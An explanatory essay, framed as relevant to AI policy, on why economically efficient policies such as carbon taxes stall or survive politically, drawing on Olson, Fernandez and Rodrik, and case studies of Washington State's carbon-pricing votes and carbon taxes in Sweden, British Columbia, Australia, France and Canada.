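# Why economically efficient AI policies stall, and what gets them adopted

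## Why efficient policies often lose politically

Economists loosely call a policy efficient when its winners gain more in total than everyone else loses. Taxes on pollution, charges for driving into crowded city centers and tariff cuts usually pass that test. Economists have recommended them for decades, but legislatures and voters have rejected many such proposals and repealed some that they first accepted. Governments now face comparable proposals for artificial intelligence (AI), including liability rules that make developers pay for harm, taxes on AI computing, licensing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and laws requiring companies to disclose information about risks. Political economy, the field that studies how interests, votes and institutions shape economic policy, has several explanations for why efficient proposals fail. These explanations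 partly conflict, and they do not all concern the same kind of failure.

### Taxes, damages and licenses

Most of these policies respond to an externality, a cost or benefit to people who have no say in the activity that causes it and neither pay nor are paid for it. A driver who joins a busy road slows everyone behind and pays them nothing for the lost time. Because drivers ignore this delay when deciding whether to drive, they drive more than is best for road users as a whole.

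The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed the standard remedy in the early twentieth century. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. Suppose two plants each emit 100 tons of a pollutant, and each ton does $40 of harm. Plant A can eliminate a ton for $10, plant B only for $70. Under a tax of $40 a ton, A eliminates all its emissions for $1,000 because that is cheaper than paying the tax, while B keeps emitting and pays $4,000 in tax, so total emissions fall by half. If a regulator instead ordered each plant to cut 50 tons, emissions would fall by the same amount, but the cleanup would cost $4,000 instead of $1,000, most of it at plant B. To set the tax, the government needs to know the harm per ton but nothing about the plants.

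The harm from each ton of carbon can be hard to estimate. Mankiw (2009), in *Smart Taxes*, contrasted two prominent estimates of the right carbon tax. William Nordhaus suggested $30 a ton, while Nicholas Stern put the damage above $300. Much of the gap came from how the two weighed the distant future. Mankiw still preferred the tax to its rivals because it lets households and firms decide how to cut back, and because it raises money that a government can use to lower taxes that discourage work and saving. Returning the proceeds to the public in that way, or through rebates or earmarked spending, is called revenue recycling.

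Liability also puts a price on harm, but the injurer pays it afterward and only if the harm occurs. Suppose a firm's product has a 5 percent chance of doing $1 million of damage, and a $20,000 precaution would lower the chance to 1 percent. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm whether or not it took reasonable care. The precaution reduces its expected damages from $50,000 to $10,000, which saves more than the precaution costs, so the firm takes it. Under negligence, the firm pays only for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. If a court would count the precaution as reasonable care, the firm again takes it, and then owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of liability, explains the difference between the rules. Both can produce the right level of care, but a careful firm under negligence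 will do too much of the risky activity because it bears only $20,000 of the $30,000 total cost.

Under licensing, an activity may not begin, or a product go on sale, until an official approves it. Economists disagree about licensing far more than about prices. An official who decides in advance often knows less about the risk than the applicant does. Licensing also keeps newcomers out, which benefits existing firms. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for that purpose.

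The other side also has a respectable economic case. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice between liability and advance regulation depends on whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm it might do, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while direct constraints suit activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Liability does little to deter a firm that cannot pay damages, a problem that recurs with AI developers. Shavell's formal model, in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), shows that neither method is always better and that using both together is generally an advantage.

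Economists support using prices as policy more than the public does. Mankiw cites a 2006 survey in which 65 percent of PhD economists in the American Economic Association wanted higher energy taxes. In a newspaper poll of the public from about the same time, only 5 percent supported a tax on driving, although 73 percent thought it important to raise fuel-efficiency standards for vehicles. Mankiw's explanation is that voters hold mistaken beliefs about economics and that politicians, many of whom privately know better, follow the voters. If he is right, the remedy is education. Most of the explanations that follow, however, show how a policy can lose even when everyone understands it well enough.

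### Small groups and large ones

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known of these explanations in 1965. A law might cost ten firms $100 million each and bring 100 million people $20 each. The public would gain $2 billion and the firms would lose $1 billion. Lowering the law's chances by just ten percentage points would be worth $10 million to each firm, so a firm can sensibly spend $5 million on lobbying to achieve that. A citizen with $20 at stake would lose by giving up an afternoon to attend a hearing. Each citizen would also get the $20 if other people did the campaigning, and so has a reason to leave it to them, which economists call free riding. The ten firms are tempted to do the same, but they can meet in one room and see who has not contributed, and any one of them has enough at stake to pay for a campaign alone. They are a concentrated interest, a small group whose members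 each stand to gain or lose enough from a policy to fight over it.

American peanut policy is a real case with the sides reversed, in which a small group kept an inefficient program in place. *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, 1997) reports that quotas, import restrictions and price supports moved an average of $255 million a year from consumers to producers between 1982 and 1987, and wasted a further $34 million. The program cost each consumer $1.23 a year and brought each peanut farmer $11,100.

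By itself, this account can't explain laws like the US Clean Air Act, which imposes heavy costs on a limited number of companies to benefit the public. The political scientist James Q. Wilson accounted for such laws by considering costs and benefits separately. Each may fall on a few people or be spread over many, which gives four types of politics.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
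|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight each other, as eastern and western coal producers did over clean-air rules | Client politics: a small group wins a favor that hardly anyone else notices, as with peanuts |
| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must rouse the public against organized opponents, as with car safety | Majoritarian politics: most people expect both to pay and to gain, as with public pensions |

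A tariff cut and a charge on a few large polluters both belong at the lower left. Wilson argues that such measures can pass, but only with the help of an entrepreneur, meaning a politician, campaigner or journalist who gets a large public to care for a while, often after a scandal or an accident. Once the public's attention moves on, the firms that pay are still there, so the measure may be less secure than it looks when it passes. A gasoline tax is harder to place because oil companies bear part of it, but millions of drivers also see it each time they fill a tank, so the companies do not have to fight it alone.

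### Why firms prefer rules to taxes

Organized firms also influence the form of a policy. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1975 that an industry will usually prefer a direct limit on an activity to a tax on it, and may even prefer the limit to no policy at all. They considered many identical competing firms, each just covering its costs. Say the product costs $10 to make and sells for $10. The government limits each firm's pollution, and the firms can comply only by producing less. The smaller supply raises the price, perhaps to $11, while the cost per unit rises to $10.30. Every firm now makes a profit of 70 cents a unit. The limit restricts output and raises profits as a cartel would, and the extra profit lasts for as long as new firms stay out. A tax would also raise the price, but the firms would have to pay for pollution that used to be free, and they would lose money until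 enough of them had left the industry.

In a comment on the article, the economist Yohe stressed the second half of the argument, that the regulated parties have the means to press their preference on the politicians who decide. Yohe also doubted part of the premise, arguing that economists' general preference for prices over quantity limits is not entirely well founded when a government is uncertain about costs and harms.

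The two plants described earlier show why every firm in an industry may oppose a tax, even when firms can clean up without producing less. The third row of the table adds cap-and-trade, which limits total emissions and divides that limit into permits that companies can buy and sell. In that row, each plant receives free permits for 50 tons, and B buys A's permits at $40.

| Policy | Plant A | Plant B | Cost of cleaning | Government revenue |
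|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each plant must cut 50 tons | Pays $500 | Pays $3,500 | $4,000 | None |
| Tax of $40 a ton | Pays $1,000 | Pays $4,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Free permits for 50 tons each | Gains $1,000 | Pays $2,000 | $1,000 | None |

Emissions fall by 100 tons in every row. The tax saves society $3,000 compared with the rule, yet both plants are $500 worse off under the tax because they pay the treasury more than the $3,000 saved. *A Framework to Compare Environmental Policies* (Fullerton, 2001) makes the same point more generally about eight instruments, including taxes, permits, regulations and legal liability. A government can design them all to be equally efficient, but they will still distribute the costs differently.

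American practice up to the 1990s fits the table in one respect. Keohane and colleagues observe that when Congress used a market instrument against pollution, it nearly always chose tradable permits and gave them away to existing polluters. But both plants do better with free permits than with the rule, so the table does not explain why Congress seldom used markets at all. To explain that, Keohane and colleagues look at the legislators instead of the firms.

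They describe a political market in which legislators supply support for a policy instrument by drafting a bill, steering it through committee or voting for it. Firms, unions and environmental groups seek that support and offer in return whatever helps legislators win reelection, such as money, endorsements, volunteers and votes. How much a legislator requires in return depends on personal ideology, the views of voters at home and the other uses of the legislator's time. The instrument that attracts the most support becomes law.

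Direct rules are politically easy for legislators to pass. Voters bear the costs through slightly higher shop prices, which are less visible than a tax rate. Legislators can announce a strict standard and quietly grant exemptions from it. Rules also let Congress decide who bears the cost and in which districts, while a market leaves that open. Many environmental groups also disliked pollution taxes, some because they saw them as licenses to pollute and others because they feared that legislators would later lower the rates. The Environmental Defense Fund was an exception. In 1990 it backed the trading of sulfur dioxide permits, arguing that cheaper emissions cuts would make deeper ones politically possible.

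Keohane and colleagues say that nobody had yet verified these explanations empirically, and the studies they review conflict. One found that federal limits on cotton dust raised the market value of cotton producers, as Buchanan and Tullock's theory predicts, but a more comprehensive study found the opposite. Another showed that legislators with a paper mill in their district voted against water-pollution controls even where the mill stood to gain an advantage over its competitors. Inefficient policies can also win without lobbying. Alesina and Passarelli (2013), in *Regulation versus Taxation*, model a simple majority vote and find that the majority may choose a rule where a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would choose a tax. The majority may also restrict an activity too severely when only a small part of the population carries it on. This is nearly the reverse of Olson's worry,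 and which of the two applies depends on whether votes or organized money determine the policy.

Some resistance to market instruments comes from people who have adapted to existing rules. In their political-market account, Keohane and colleagues therefore expected these instruments to do better on problems that nobody had yet regulated, a forecast that matters for a new technology. Their example was climate change, but Washington State's voters later rejected carbon pricing twice, so the absence of existing rules is at best a modest advantage.

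### When voters cannot tell whether they will gain

The explanations so far assume that people know whether they would gain or lose from a reform. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991) showed that, even without lobbying or misunderstanding, a majority can vote down a reform that would benefit a majority if some voters don't know whether they will gain or lose.

Suppose a reform would give 51 of 100 voters $5 each and cost the other 49 $1 each, for a net gain of $206. If all the voters knew whether they would gain or lose, the reform would pass by 51 to 49. Now suppose that 49 voters are sure they will gain. The other 51 know that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, but not which two. Each of them expects (2 × $5 − 49 × $1) ÷ 51, a loss of about 76 cents, so all 51 vote no and the reform fails by two votes.

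If a government had enacted the reform anyway, the two unknown winners would have learned that they gained from it. At the next vote, 51 people would want to keep the reform, the same number that had opposed it.

Fernandez and Rodrik's own example uses different figures but works the same way. In it, 60 percent of the population would gain 0.2 each and 40 percent would lose 0.2 each. Only 40 percent of the population know in advance that they will win. The other 60 percent each have a one-in-three chance of winning, so they expect to lose 0.067 on average and vote the reform down. They had trade in mind. A worker in a protected industry may know that lower tariffs will create better jobs elsewhere but not whether he or she could learn to do one.

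Uncertainty can also lead voters to approve a reform that leaves most of them worse off. In a second example, 30 percent of the population would gain 0.3 each and 70 percent would lose 0.067 each. Only a tenth of the population can be sure of winning, but the rest expect a small gain of 0.015 and vote yes. Most of them then find that they have lost, and they can repeal the reform at the next opportunity. When voters reject a reform, nobody finds out how they would have fared, so a good reform that fails at the first vote stays rejected. This asymmetry produces what Fernandez and Rodrik call status quo bias, here a tendency to reject a change that the same people would keep once it was in place.

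Fernandez and Rodrik warn that a promise to compensate a reform's losers may not be credible. Once the reform is in force and a majority wants to keep it, that majority no longer needs the losers' consent and can stop paying them. The warning applies to any plan to win votes for a tax by pledging to return the money, unless something makes the pledge hard to break.

As evidence, Fernandez and Rodrik cite trade reforms in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Authoritarian governments imposed these reforms against the wishes of businesses, which later became the reforms' staunchest defenders. The cases fit the argument, but Fernandez and Rodrik offer them as illustrations, and a few successes cannot show how often imposed reforms fail.

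In a 2004 comment also titled *Resistance to Reform*, Ciccone objected that the bias does not follow from Fernandez and Rodrik's own model of trade. Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform they would have rejected if informed, and that reform can last. For example, lower tariffs might raise what each of 100 workers in a declining industry could earn in another industry by a total of $10,000. A worker must spend $2,000 on training before learning the remaining cost of moving, which is nothing for 40 of them and $9,000 for the other 60. Workers who stay lose a little because prices change. If all 100 knew their costs in advance, the 60 would see that moving meant a $1,000 loss and would vote no. Because they don't know, each worker expects a gain of $2,600 and votes yes. After the training, even the 60 find it worthwhile to move, since the $10,000 gain exceeds the remaining $9,000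 cost. By the second vote they have moved and paid these costs, so they want to keep the reform.

Ciccone adds that uncertainty is purely beneficial when all voters are equally uncertain, because voters who know only the overall distribution of gains and losses will pass a reform exactly when the total gain exceeds the total loss. In the electorate of 100, if nobody knew their own outcome, each voter would expect to gain $2.06 and the reform would pass unanimously. It fails in the original example because knowledge is uneven, and the people who are sure of their position are all winners but too few to pass it. A harmful reform that gave 51 people $1 each and cost 49 people $5 each would pass if voters knew their own outcomes but fail if none of them did. Uncertainty about who gains is therefore not enough reason on its own to expect a proposal to fail. The result depends on who is uncertain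 and whether the people who are sure of their position make up a majority.

### Rejection, repeal and survival

A policy may never become law, may become law and be repealed by a later government or electorate, or may become law and stay. A fourth possibility is that voters first reject a reform and later accept it, but this does not happen in Fernandez and Rodrik's model as long as the periods between votes are equally long. Outside the model, people can also learn about a reform by watching a neighboring city or living through a trial. Stockholm held a trial of a congestion charge, and opinion turned in favor of the charge once it was running.

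Olson's account and the expected loss of the 51 uncertain voters mainly help explain whether a proposal passes. A policy that passes may still be repealed for at least two reasons. Most people may find that it leaves them worse off, or a small group of losers may keep opposing it after the public attention that helped it pass has faded. The two cases can look alike in a legislature's voting record, but a better design might fix the first problem and would do little about the second.

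A policy's durability, meaning whether it survives later elections, referendums, lawsuits and changes of government, also affects the first vote on it. Workers will not pay for retraining, and firms will not rebuild a plant, for a policy they expect to disappear within a few years. Fernandez and Rodrik show that voters may therefore reject a reform they would have accepted as permanent. Once people have paid to adapt, they support keeping the policy, as the retrained workers do in Ciccone's argument. Free permits create such supporters immediately, because the firms that hold them would lose an asset if the policy were repealed. A tax paid into the general budget costs firms money and gives no particular group a reason to defend it, unless the government returns the money in a form that people notice and would miss.

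## Washington State's votes on carbon pricing

Voters in Washington State have decided three ballot initiatives on carbon pricing. These are proposed laws that go to a statewide vote if campaigners collect enough signatures. In 2016 voters rejected a carbon tax that would have funded cuts in other taxes, and in 2018 they rejected a carbon fee that would have funded climate projects. The legislature later passed a cap-and-trade law, and in 2024 voters chose by a wide margin to keep it, although its price per ton had at times been far higher than the starting rate of either rejected proposal.

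### Two designs, two defeats

The economist Yoram Bauman led the 2016 campaign for Initiative 732, a carbon tax. His small group, Carbon Washington, wanted a tax that moderates and conservatives could accept, so it promised to return the revenue. Initiative 1631, in 2018, came from a broad alliance of environmental, labor and social justice groups that preferred to spend the revenue. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) is the main study of the two votes and the source for the details below.

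| | Initiative 732 (2016) | Initiative 1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge per ton of carbon dioxide** | $15, then $25 after six months, rising 3.5% a year to $100 | $15 from 2020, rising $2 a year until the state met its emissions goals |
| **Use of the money** | Sales tax cut from 6.5% to 5.5%, business tax on manufacturers cut almost to zero, rebates for low-income workers | 70% for clean air and energy, 25% for water and forests, 5% for communities |
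| **Spending in support** | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
| **Spending against** | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |
| **Result** | 40.75% yes, 59.25% no | 43.44% yes, 56.56% no |

The alliance already existed in 2016 and offered to work with Carbon Washington on a joint measure, but the talks failed. Most of the alliance's members then opposed Initiative 732 or, like the Sierra Club, declined to support it. Some feared that it would reduce state revenue. Many wanted the carbon tax money spent on green jobs and poor communities, and believed that this would also poll better. They also complained that Carbon Washington had not involved those communities in designing the measure.

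Revenue neutrality was a weak selling point because nobody could prove it. Carbon Washington forecast a small gain in state revenue, but the legislature's nonpartisan staff calculated that the measure could cost the state $675 million over four years, as the science magazine Eos reported. Kaiser Aluminum became the largest donor against the initiative even though the plan included a tax cut for manufacturers. On the left, the president of the think tank Demos dismissed the plan's tax relief as "tax cuts for corporations," and the Carbon Tax Center (2018) later said this remark helped defeat the initiative.

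Initiative 1631 had a much wider coalition. According to High Country News, health workers and leaders of nearly two dozen tribal nations joined the environmental groups and unions. The Nature Conservancy gave $3.4 million, and Bill Gates and Michael Bloomberg gave $1 million each. But it also drew far richer opponents. Three oil companies, BP, Phillips 66 and Andeavor, supplied more than four-fifths of the $31.6 million spent against it. BP alone gave about $13 million, even though it professed to support a carbon tax, as the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out in *Oil Companies Spent Record Amounts to Successfully Block WA Carbon Fee*. The opposing campaign told voters that the fee would be expensive for families and small businesses, unfair, and unlikely to achieve much.

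The oil companies' campaign is a clear example of opposition from a concentrated interest, but money cannot explain both defeats. Supporters of Initiative 732 outspent its opponents by more than two to one and still lost by 18 points. Initiative 1631 lost by a smaller margin, 13 points, even though its opponents spent more than its supporters. Washington's voters seldom approve tax initiatives of any kind. The Sightline Institute, a regional think tank, counted 20 initiatives to raise taxes between 1914 and 2017, of which only five won (*I-1631 Didn't Pass, but Neither Do Most of Voters' Tax or Fee Initiatives*, 2018).

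### Who voted for which design

Anderson and colleagues compared results in 6,038 precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes, to find out who supported each measure. They left out precincts with changed boundaries or very few voters. They measured each precinct's ideology using its votes on twelve other ballot measures, on subjects such as gun control, the minimum wage and campaign finance, and calculated the single left-to-right scale that best summarized those votes. Precincts' positions on this scale accounted for 91 percent of the variation in their votes on the carbon measures. Support was on average 81 percentage points lower in the most conservative precinct than in the most liberal one. The Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote predicted the results almost as well.

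The 91 percent figure describes differences between places, and averaging the votes within each place hides disagreements among neighbors. When Anderson and colleagues surveyed individuals, ideology explained only 28 percent of the variation in their support. The 91 percent figure also does not explain why the average precinct voted no.

Precincts with more car commuters and larger homes, which use more energy, gave the measures less support than otherwise similar precincts. Anderson and colleagues estimate that either measure would have cost the average person about $266 a year. This cost varied little between precincts, so it explains little of the difference between Seattle's vote and the rural east's, but it lowered support everywhere. The average voter seems to have given almost no weight to the promised benefits, whether tax cuts or green projects. This estimate is less certain than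 the voting patterns, since drivers and owners of large homes may dislike carbon taxes for reasons the study did not measure. Still, it fits Fernandez and Rodrik's warning that voters may not believe a promise of compensation.

The two designs appealed to different people. Initiative 1631 did 12.5 points better than Initiative 732 in the most liberal tenth of the electorate, and slightly worse in conservative areas. Statewide, its gain was only 2.7 points. Even if the most liberal 60 percent of the electorate had swung as strongly as the most liberal tenth, Initiative 1631 would still have lost, with 47.6 percent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing spending over tax cuts, because the 2018 campaign also cost ten times as much, took place in a midterm year, and used the word "fee" on the ballot where the earlier measure had used "tax."

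Either design should have had a better chance in Washington than in most states. Washington gets much of its electricity from hydroelectric dams, and it gave Hillary Clinton her tenth-highest state vote share in 2016 (Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, 2019). Anderson and colleagues used the precinct results to forecast how other states would vote if they had the same campaigns. In the 2019 draft, they forecast that only Vermont would pass the spending version, with 50.2 percent of the vote, but Vermont does not allow citizens' initiatives. In the journal version, Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2023) forecast that no state, including Vermont, would pass either measure.

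### Why the polls looked better

Opinion polls show much more support than these forecasts. In a national survey in 2018, 68 percent of Americans said that fossil-fuel companies should have to pay a carbon tax. In Washington, a poll a month before the vote on Initiative 1631 found 50 percent in favor and 36 percent against.

To find the reason, Anderson and colleagues ran a national survey on election day in 2018 and the day before. They described Initiative 1631 in its official wording to about 3,800 people and asked residents of other states how they would vote on the same measure at home. After adjustment for party and demographics, support was 67 percent nationwide. But support among Washington residents was about 20 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with similar views and backgrounds.

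Anderson and colleagues attribute the 20-point gap to the two real carbon tax campaigns that Washington residents, unlike other respondents, had lived through. The gap does not seem to arise because Washington residents cared less about the environment than their general politics would suggest. They answered much like everyone else on the survey's questions about eleven other energy and environmental issues, such as oil drilling in the Arctic and the Kyoto climate treaty.

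The exact size of the effect is doubtful. The sample included fewer than a hundred people from Washington if it matched the distribution of the population, and the abstract of the 2023 version no longer mentions the 20-point figure. The survey also overstated the yes vote in Washington, although the same sample predicted votes for the House of Representatives well. People who answer online surveys may therefore support carbon taxes more than others of the same age and party.

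Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways in which a campaign could reduce support, but they cannot separate the effects with their data. Opponents can tell voters things that a poll question leaves out, as when the campaign against Initiative 1631 called the fee a $2.3 billion energy tax. Voters may also become more cautious when a change might really happen. And the side with more money can repeat its message more often. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier research on California, which found that initiatives starting with 51 percent support end up with about 40 percent when opponents spend twice as much as supporters.

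### The law that voters kept

Carbon pricing had also failed three times in the legislature between 2013 and 2018. In 2021 the Democratic majority passed the Climate Commitment Act over Republican opposition. Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 2117, Prohibit Carbon Tax Credit Trading and Repeal Carbon Cap-and-Invest* describes how the law works. It created a cap-and-trade program whose cap falls over time. Businesses that emit more than 25,000 tons a year must hold a permit, called an allowance, for each ton, and the state sells allowances at quarterly auctions. The program covers about three-quarters of the state's emissions. It gives free allowances to energy-intensive manufacturers that face competition from outside the state, and it exempts farm and aviation fuel. The auction money pays for transportation, clean energy and conservation, much as Initiative 1631 would have.

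The auctions began in 2023, and the price soon reached $63 a ton, according to Ford (2026), in *Washington nears final step in joining California-Quebec carbon market*. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 9 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If fuel companies passed on the whole cost, that price would add about 56 cents to a gallon, compared with 13 cents at Initiative 1631's starting rate of $15 a ton.

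Brian Heywood, a hedge fund manager, gave $6.4 million to a campaign to repeal this law and several others. Initiative 2117 would have ended the program and barred state agencies from running another like it. Heywood called the program "a sneaky tax" that added nearly 50 cents to a gallon of gasoline. In November 2024, 61.95 percent of voters rejected the repeal. The share of voters siding with carbon pricing was 18.5 points higher than in 2018.

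### Why the repeal failed

The law exists because a majority of lawmakers could adopt what a majority of voters had twice rejected. That alone does not explain why it survived, because voters also decided whether to repeal it. But by acting first, the legislature had made the carbon price the status quo. A voter who was unsure and preferred to leave things alone would have voted against adopting a carbon price in 2016 and 2018, and against repealing it in 2024.

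The polls are consistent with this explanation. The pollster Stuart Elway surveyed voters shortly before each of the three elections. Audubon, the bird conservation group's magazine, reported the 2016 figures.

| Proposal | Elway poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a carbon tax (2016) | 40% yes, 32% no, 28% undecided | 41% yes, 59% no |
| Adopt a carbon fee (2018) | 50% yes, 36% no, 14% undecided | 43% yes, 57% no |
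| Repeal cap-and-trade (2024) | 31% yes, 46% no, 23% undecided | 38% yes, 62% no |

In each case the no side gained at least 16 points between the poll and the election, while the yes side never gained more than seven. The 2018 and 2024 polls each surveyed only about 400 people, so the exact changes mean little, but the pattern fits the view that undecided voters tend to reject change.

The other 2024 ballot results also suggest that voters were protecting more than carbon pricing. They rejected a repeal of the state's new capital gains tax, which got 36 percent of the vote, and a measure to make its long-term care insurance program optional, which got 45 percent. One campaign group urged them to reject all of these measures as the project of a rich man seeking tax cuts. The same voters narrowly approved a measure to protect the use of natural gas, so they did not reject every change or support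 every climate policy.

Voters may also have kept cap-and-trade because its price had fallen by the time they voted. Ford reports that allowance prices dropped sharply in 2024 during the repeal campaign, presumably because companies saw little reason to pay for permits that might soon be worthless. By lowering prices, the threat of repeal may have weakened the case for it. A weaker explanation is that people notice the price less under cap-and-trade than under a tax. After the 2018 defeat, *Lessons for Washington from a carbon-tax autopsy*, published by Cascade PBS, suggested that a policy without an explicit tax might do better. It did, but probably not because the cost was hidden. The repeal campaign talked constantly about gasoline prices, and the ballot described the program as "carbon tax credit trading." Initiative 1631 had also avoided the word "tax," without much success.

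By 2024 the program had also raised billions of dollars, and many organizations had a stake in how it was spent. Unions representing teachers, firefighters and state employees opposed the repeal, as did the Puyallup Tribe. Construction unions and the Seattle chamber of commerce warned of cuts to roads and jobs. Amazon and Microsoft also opposed the repeal, and so did BP, which had been the largest donor against Initiative 1631 six years earlier. Campaigners for that initiative could only promise benefits, and one who knocked on doors around Spokane told High Country News that voters expected never to benefit from the money. The endorsements in 2024 show who wanted to keep the program, but not what persuaded ordinary voters. A better test of whether the spending persuaded them would compare precincts that received funded projects with similar precincts that did not.

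The wording of the ballot title helped bring the spending to voters' attention. It ended with the statement that the repeal "would decrease funding for investments in transportation, clean air, renewable energy," and other purposes. In May 2024, an Elway poll that omitted this sentence and mentioned increased fuel costs found 41 percent for repeal and 31 percent against. In September, a poll using the official ballot title found 30 percent for and 46 percent against. The margin shifted by 26 points, but the campaign had continued during the four months between the polls. A pollster could have isolated the effect of the wording by randomly assigning each half of a single sample to one version. The timing of the election is a less convincing explanation, since Initiative 732 was also on the ballot in a presidential year and lost heavily.

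Three votes are too few to show how much each of these causes contributed, because the type of policy, the existing law, the ballot wording, the balance of spending and perhaps public concern about the climate all changed between 2018 and 2024. The votes do show that an electorate that rejects a carbon price may still keep one already in force. They are weaker evidence of whether a conservative state would keep such a law, or whether its legislature would pass one.

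The Washington program remains in force and had raised just over $5 billion by the autumn of 2026. Its allowance price has been erratic, peaking at $70 a ton in December 2025 and falling to $39 by the following September. The state plans to join the carbon market of California and Quebec in 2027, where allowances have stayed close to $30. A steadier and lower price would weaken the repeal campaign's main complaint, but it could also reduce funding for the projects the program's defenders want to protect.

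## Carbon taxes that were enacted, repealed or kept

Washington's voters twice rejected a carbon price but later voted to keep one that was already in force. Australia, however, repealed its carbon tax after two years, Canada ended its consumer charge after six, and British Columbia abolished its tax after almost 17. France still collects its carbon tax but has not raised it since mass protests in 2018. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, and its rate eventually rose far above the others.

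| | Rate per ton | Main use of the revenue | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sweden** | SEK 250 in 1991, above SEK 1,300 (about €120) by 2023 | General budget, alongside income tax cuts | In force |
| **British Columbia** | C$10 in 2008, C$80 in 2024 | Tax cuts, and after 2017 also general spending | Ended in April 2025 |
| **Australia** | A$23 in 2012, A$24.15 in 2013 | Income tax cuts, higher pensions and benefits, aid to industry | Ended in July 2014 |
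| **France** | €7 in 2014, €44.60 in 2018 | Mostly the general budget | In force at the 2018 rate |
| **Canada (consumer charge)** | C$20 in 2019, C$80 in 2024 | Rebates to households | Ended in April 2025 |

Party politics fits the record of these carbon taxes better than the use of their revenue does. Sweden's tax lasted, and no large party there built a campaign on abolishing it. In Australia and Canada, the main opposition party did. Sweden and France both put most of the revenue into the general budget, with opposite results, and Canada dropped its charge even though it returned the money to households.

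### Two long-lived taxes

Sweden's Social Democratic government introduced its carbon tax in 1991 as part of a large reform that cut income taxes. It also halved the existing energy taxes on fuels, so prices rose by less than the new rate implied. A center-right government took office later that year and kept the tax, but in 1993 it lowered the rate for manufacturers to a quarter of what households paid. Later governments raised the general rate in steps and gradually withdrew the manufacturers' discount. Many households avoided the tax on heating oil by connecting to district heating, which pipes hot water from a central plant that often burns wood waste. Drivers had fewer ways to avoid the tax, and Swedish governments cut taxes on motor fuel after prices jumped in 2022.

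In British Columbia, a center-right government introduced a carbon tax in 2008 and promised by law to return all the revenue through tax cuts. The New Democrats, the main party of the left, campaigned against the tax in 2009 and lost. They came to power in 2017, dropped the legal promise, and raised the rate. Fernandez and Rodrik had warned that governments could later drop promises of compensation.

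By then the tax had supporters in both main parties, but it was no longer only the province's choice, because federal law required every province to price carbon from 2019. When the federal government removed its consumer charge in 2025, British Columbia announced that it would cancel its next increase and abolish its tax on the same day (KPMG, *Prepare for Carbon Price Changes on April 1, 2025*, 2025). Residents lost a credit for people on low and middle incomes but kept the income tax cuts of 2008, so most of them had little to lose from repeal.

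### Australia's repeal and France's freeze

Australia's Labor prime minister, Julia Gillard, promised before the 2010 election not to introduce a carbon tax. The election left Labor dependent on the Greens, who wanted one, and parliament passed a carbon price the next year. It applied to a few hundred large emitters at a fixed rate and was due to become a cap-and-trade program in 2015. To compensate households, the government increased pensions and benefits and raised the tax-free income threshold from A$6,000 to A$18,200.

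Tony Abbott, Australia's opposition leader, made repeal the main promise of his 2013 campaign and won. His government abolished the carbon price in 2014 but let households keep their existing tax cuts and benefit increases. Repeal therefore offered voters lower electricity bills at no visible cost. No later government has restored the carbon price. Since 2023 Australia has instead set declining emissions limits for its largest industrial sites. Sites that exceed their limits can buy credits.

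The French tax rose much faster than Sweden's. By 2018 the increases since 2014 had added about 10 cents to a liter of gasoline, and the government planned to nearly double the rate to €86.20 by 2022. Douenne and Fabre (2020), in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, note that most of the growing revenue went to the budget rather than to households. In November 2018, with oil prices high, a petition against fuel prices grew into the Yellow Vests movement, whose supporters blocked roundabouts and marched in Paris every Saturday. The protests led the government to cancel the planned increases, but the existing rate stayed in place, much as Washington's existing policy did when voters rejected repeal.

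### Canada's consumer charge

The Liberal government of Justin Trudeau introduced Canada's charge in 2019 in provinces that did not price carbon adequately themselves. It applied at first in four of the ten provinces, and later in all except Quebec and British Columbia. The government returned most of the money to households based on the number of adults and children, with a supplement for rural residents. Small and medium-sized businesses also received a share, worth C$623 million for the final year, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025).

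Canada's carbon charge survived a Supreme Court challenge and two federal elections. Its rate was due to rise from C$80 a ton in 2024 to C$170 in 2030. At C$80, the charge was 17.61 cents a liter of gasoline, according to a finance official in Narcity's *Everything you need to know about gas prices & rebates*. That is nearly C$9 on a 50-liter tank. In 2023, after two years of high inflation, Trudeau suspended the charge on heating oil for three years. This mainly helped the Atlantic provinces, and politicians elsewhere asked why their voters did not get the same relief. The Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre made opposition to the tax central to his election message, according to Energy Connects' *Trudeau Carbon Tax in Crosshairs as Report Sparks Fresh Debate*.

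The Liberals ended the charge themselves after Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau in March 2025. Within a day, his government issued regulations setting the rate to zero from April 1. EY (2025) reports that the government also canceled the rebate and said it would refocus carbon pricing on industry. The Liberals won the election four weeks after the charge ended. The Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price from Canadian law* (2025) set out the plan to repeal the charge permanently.

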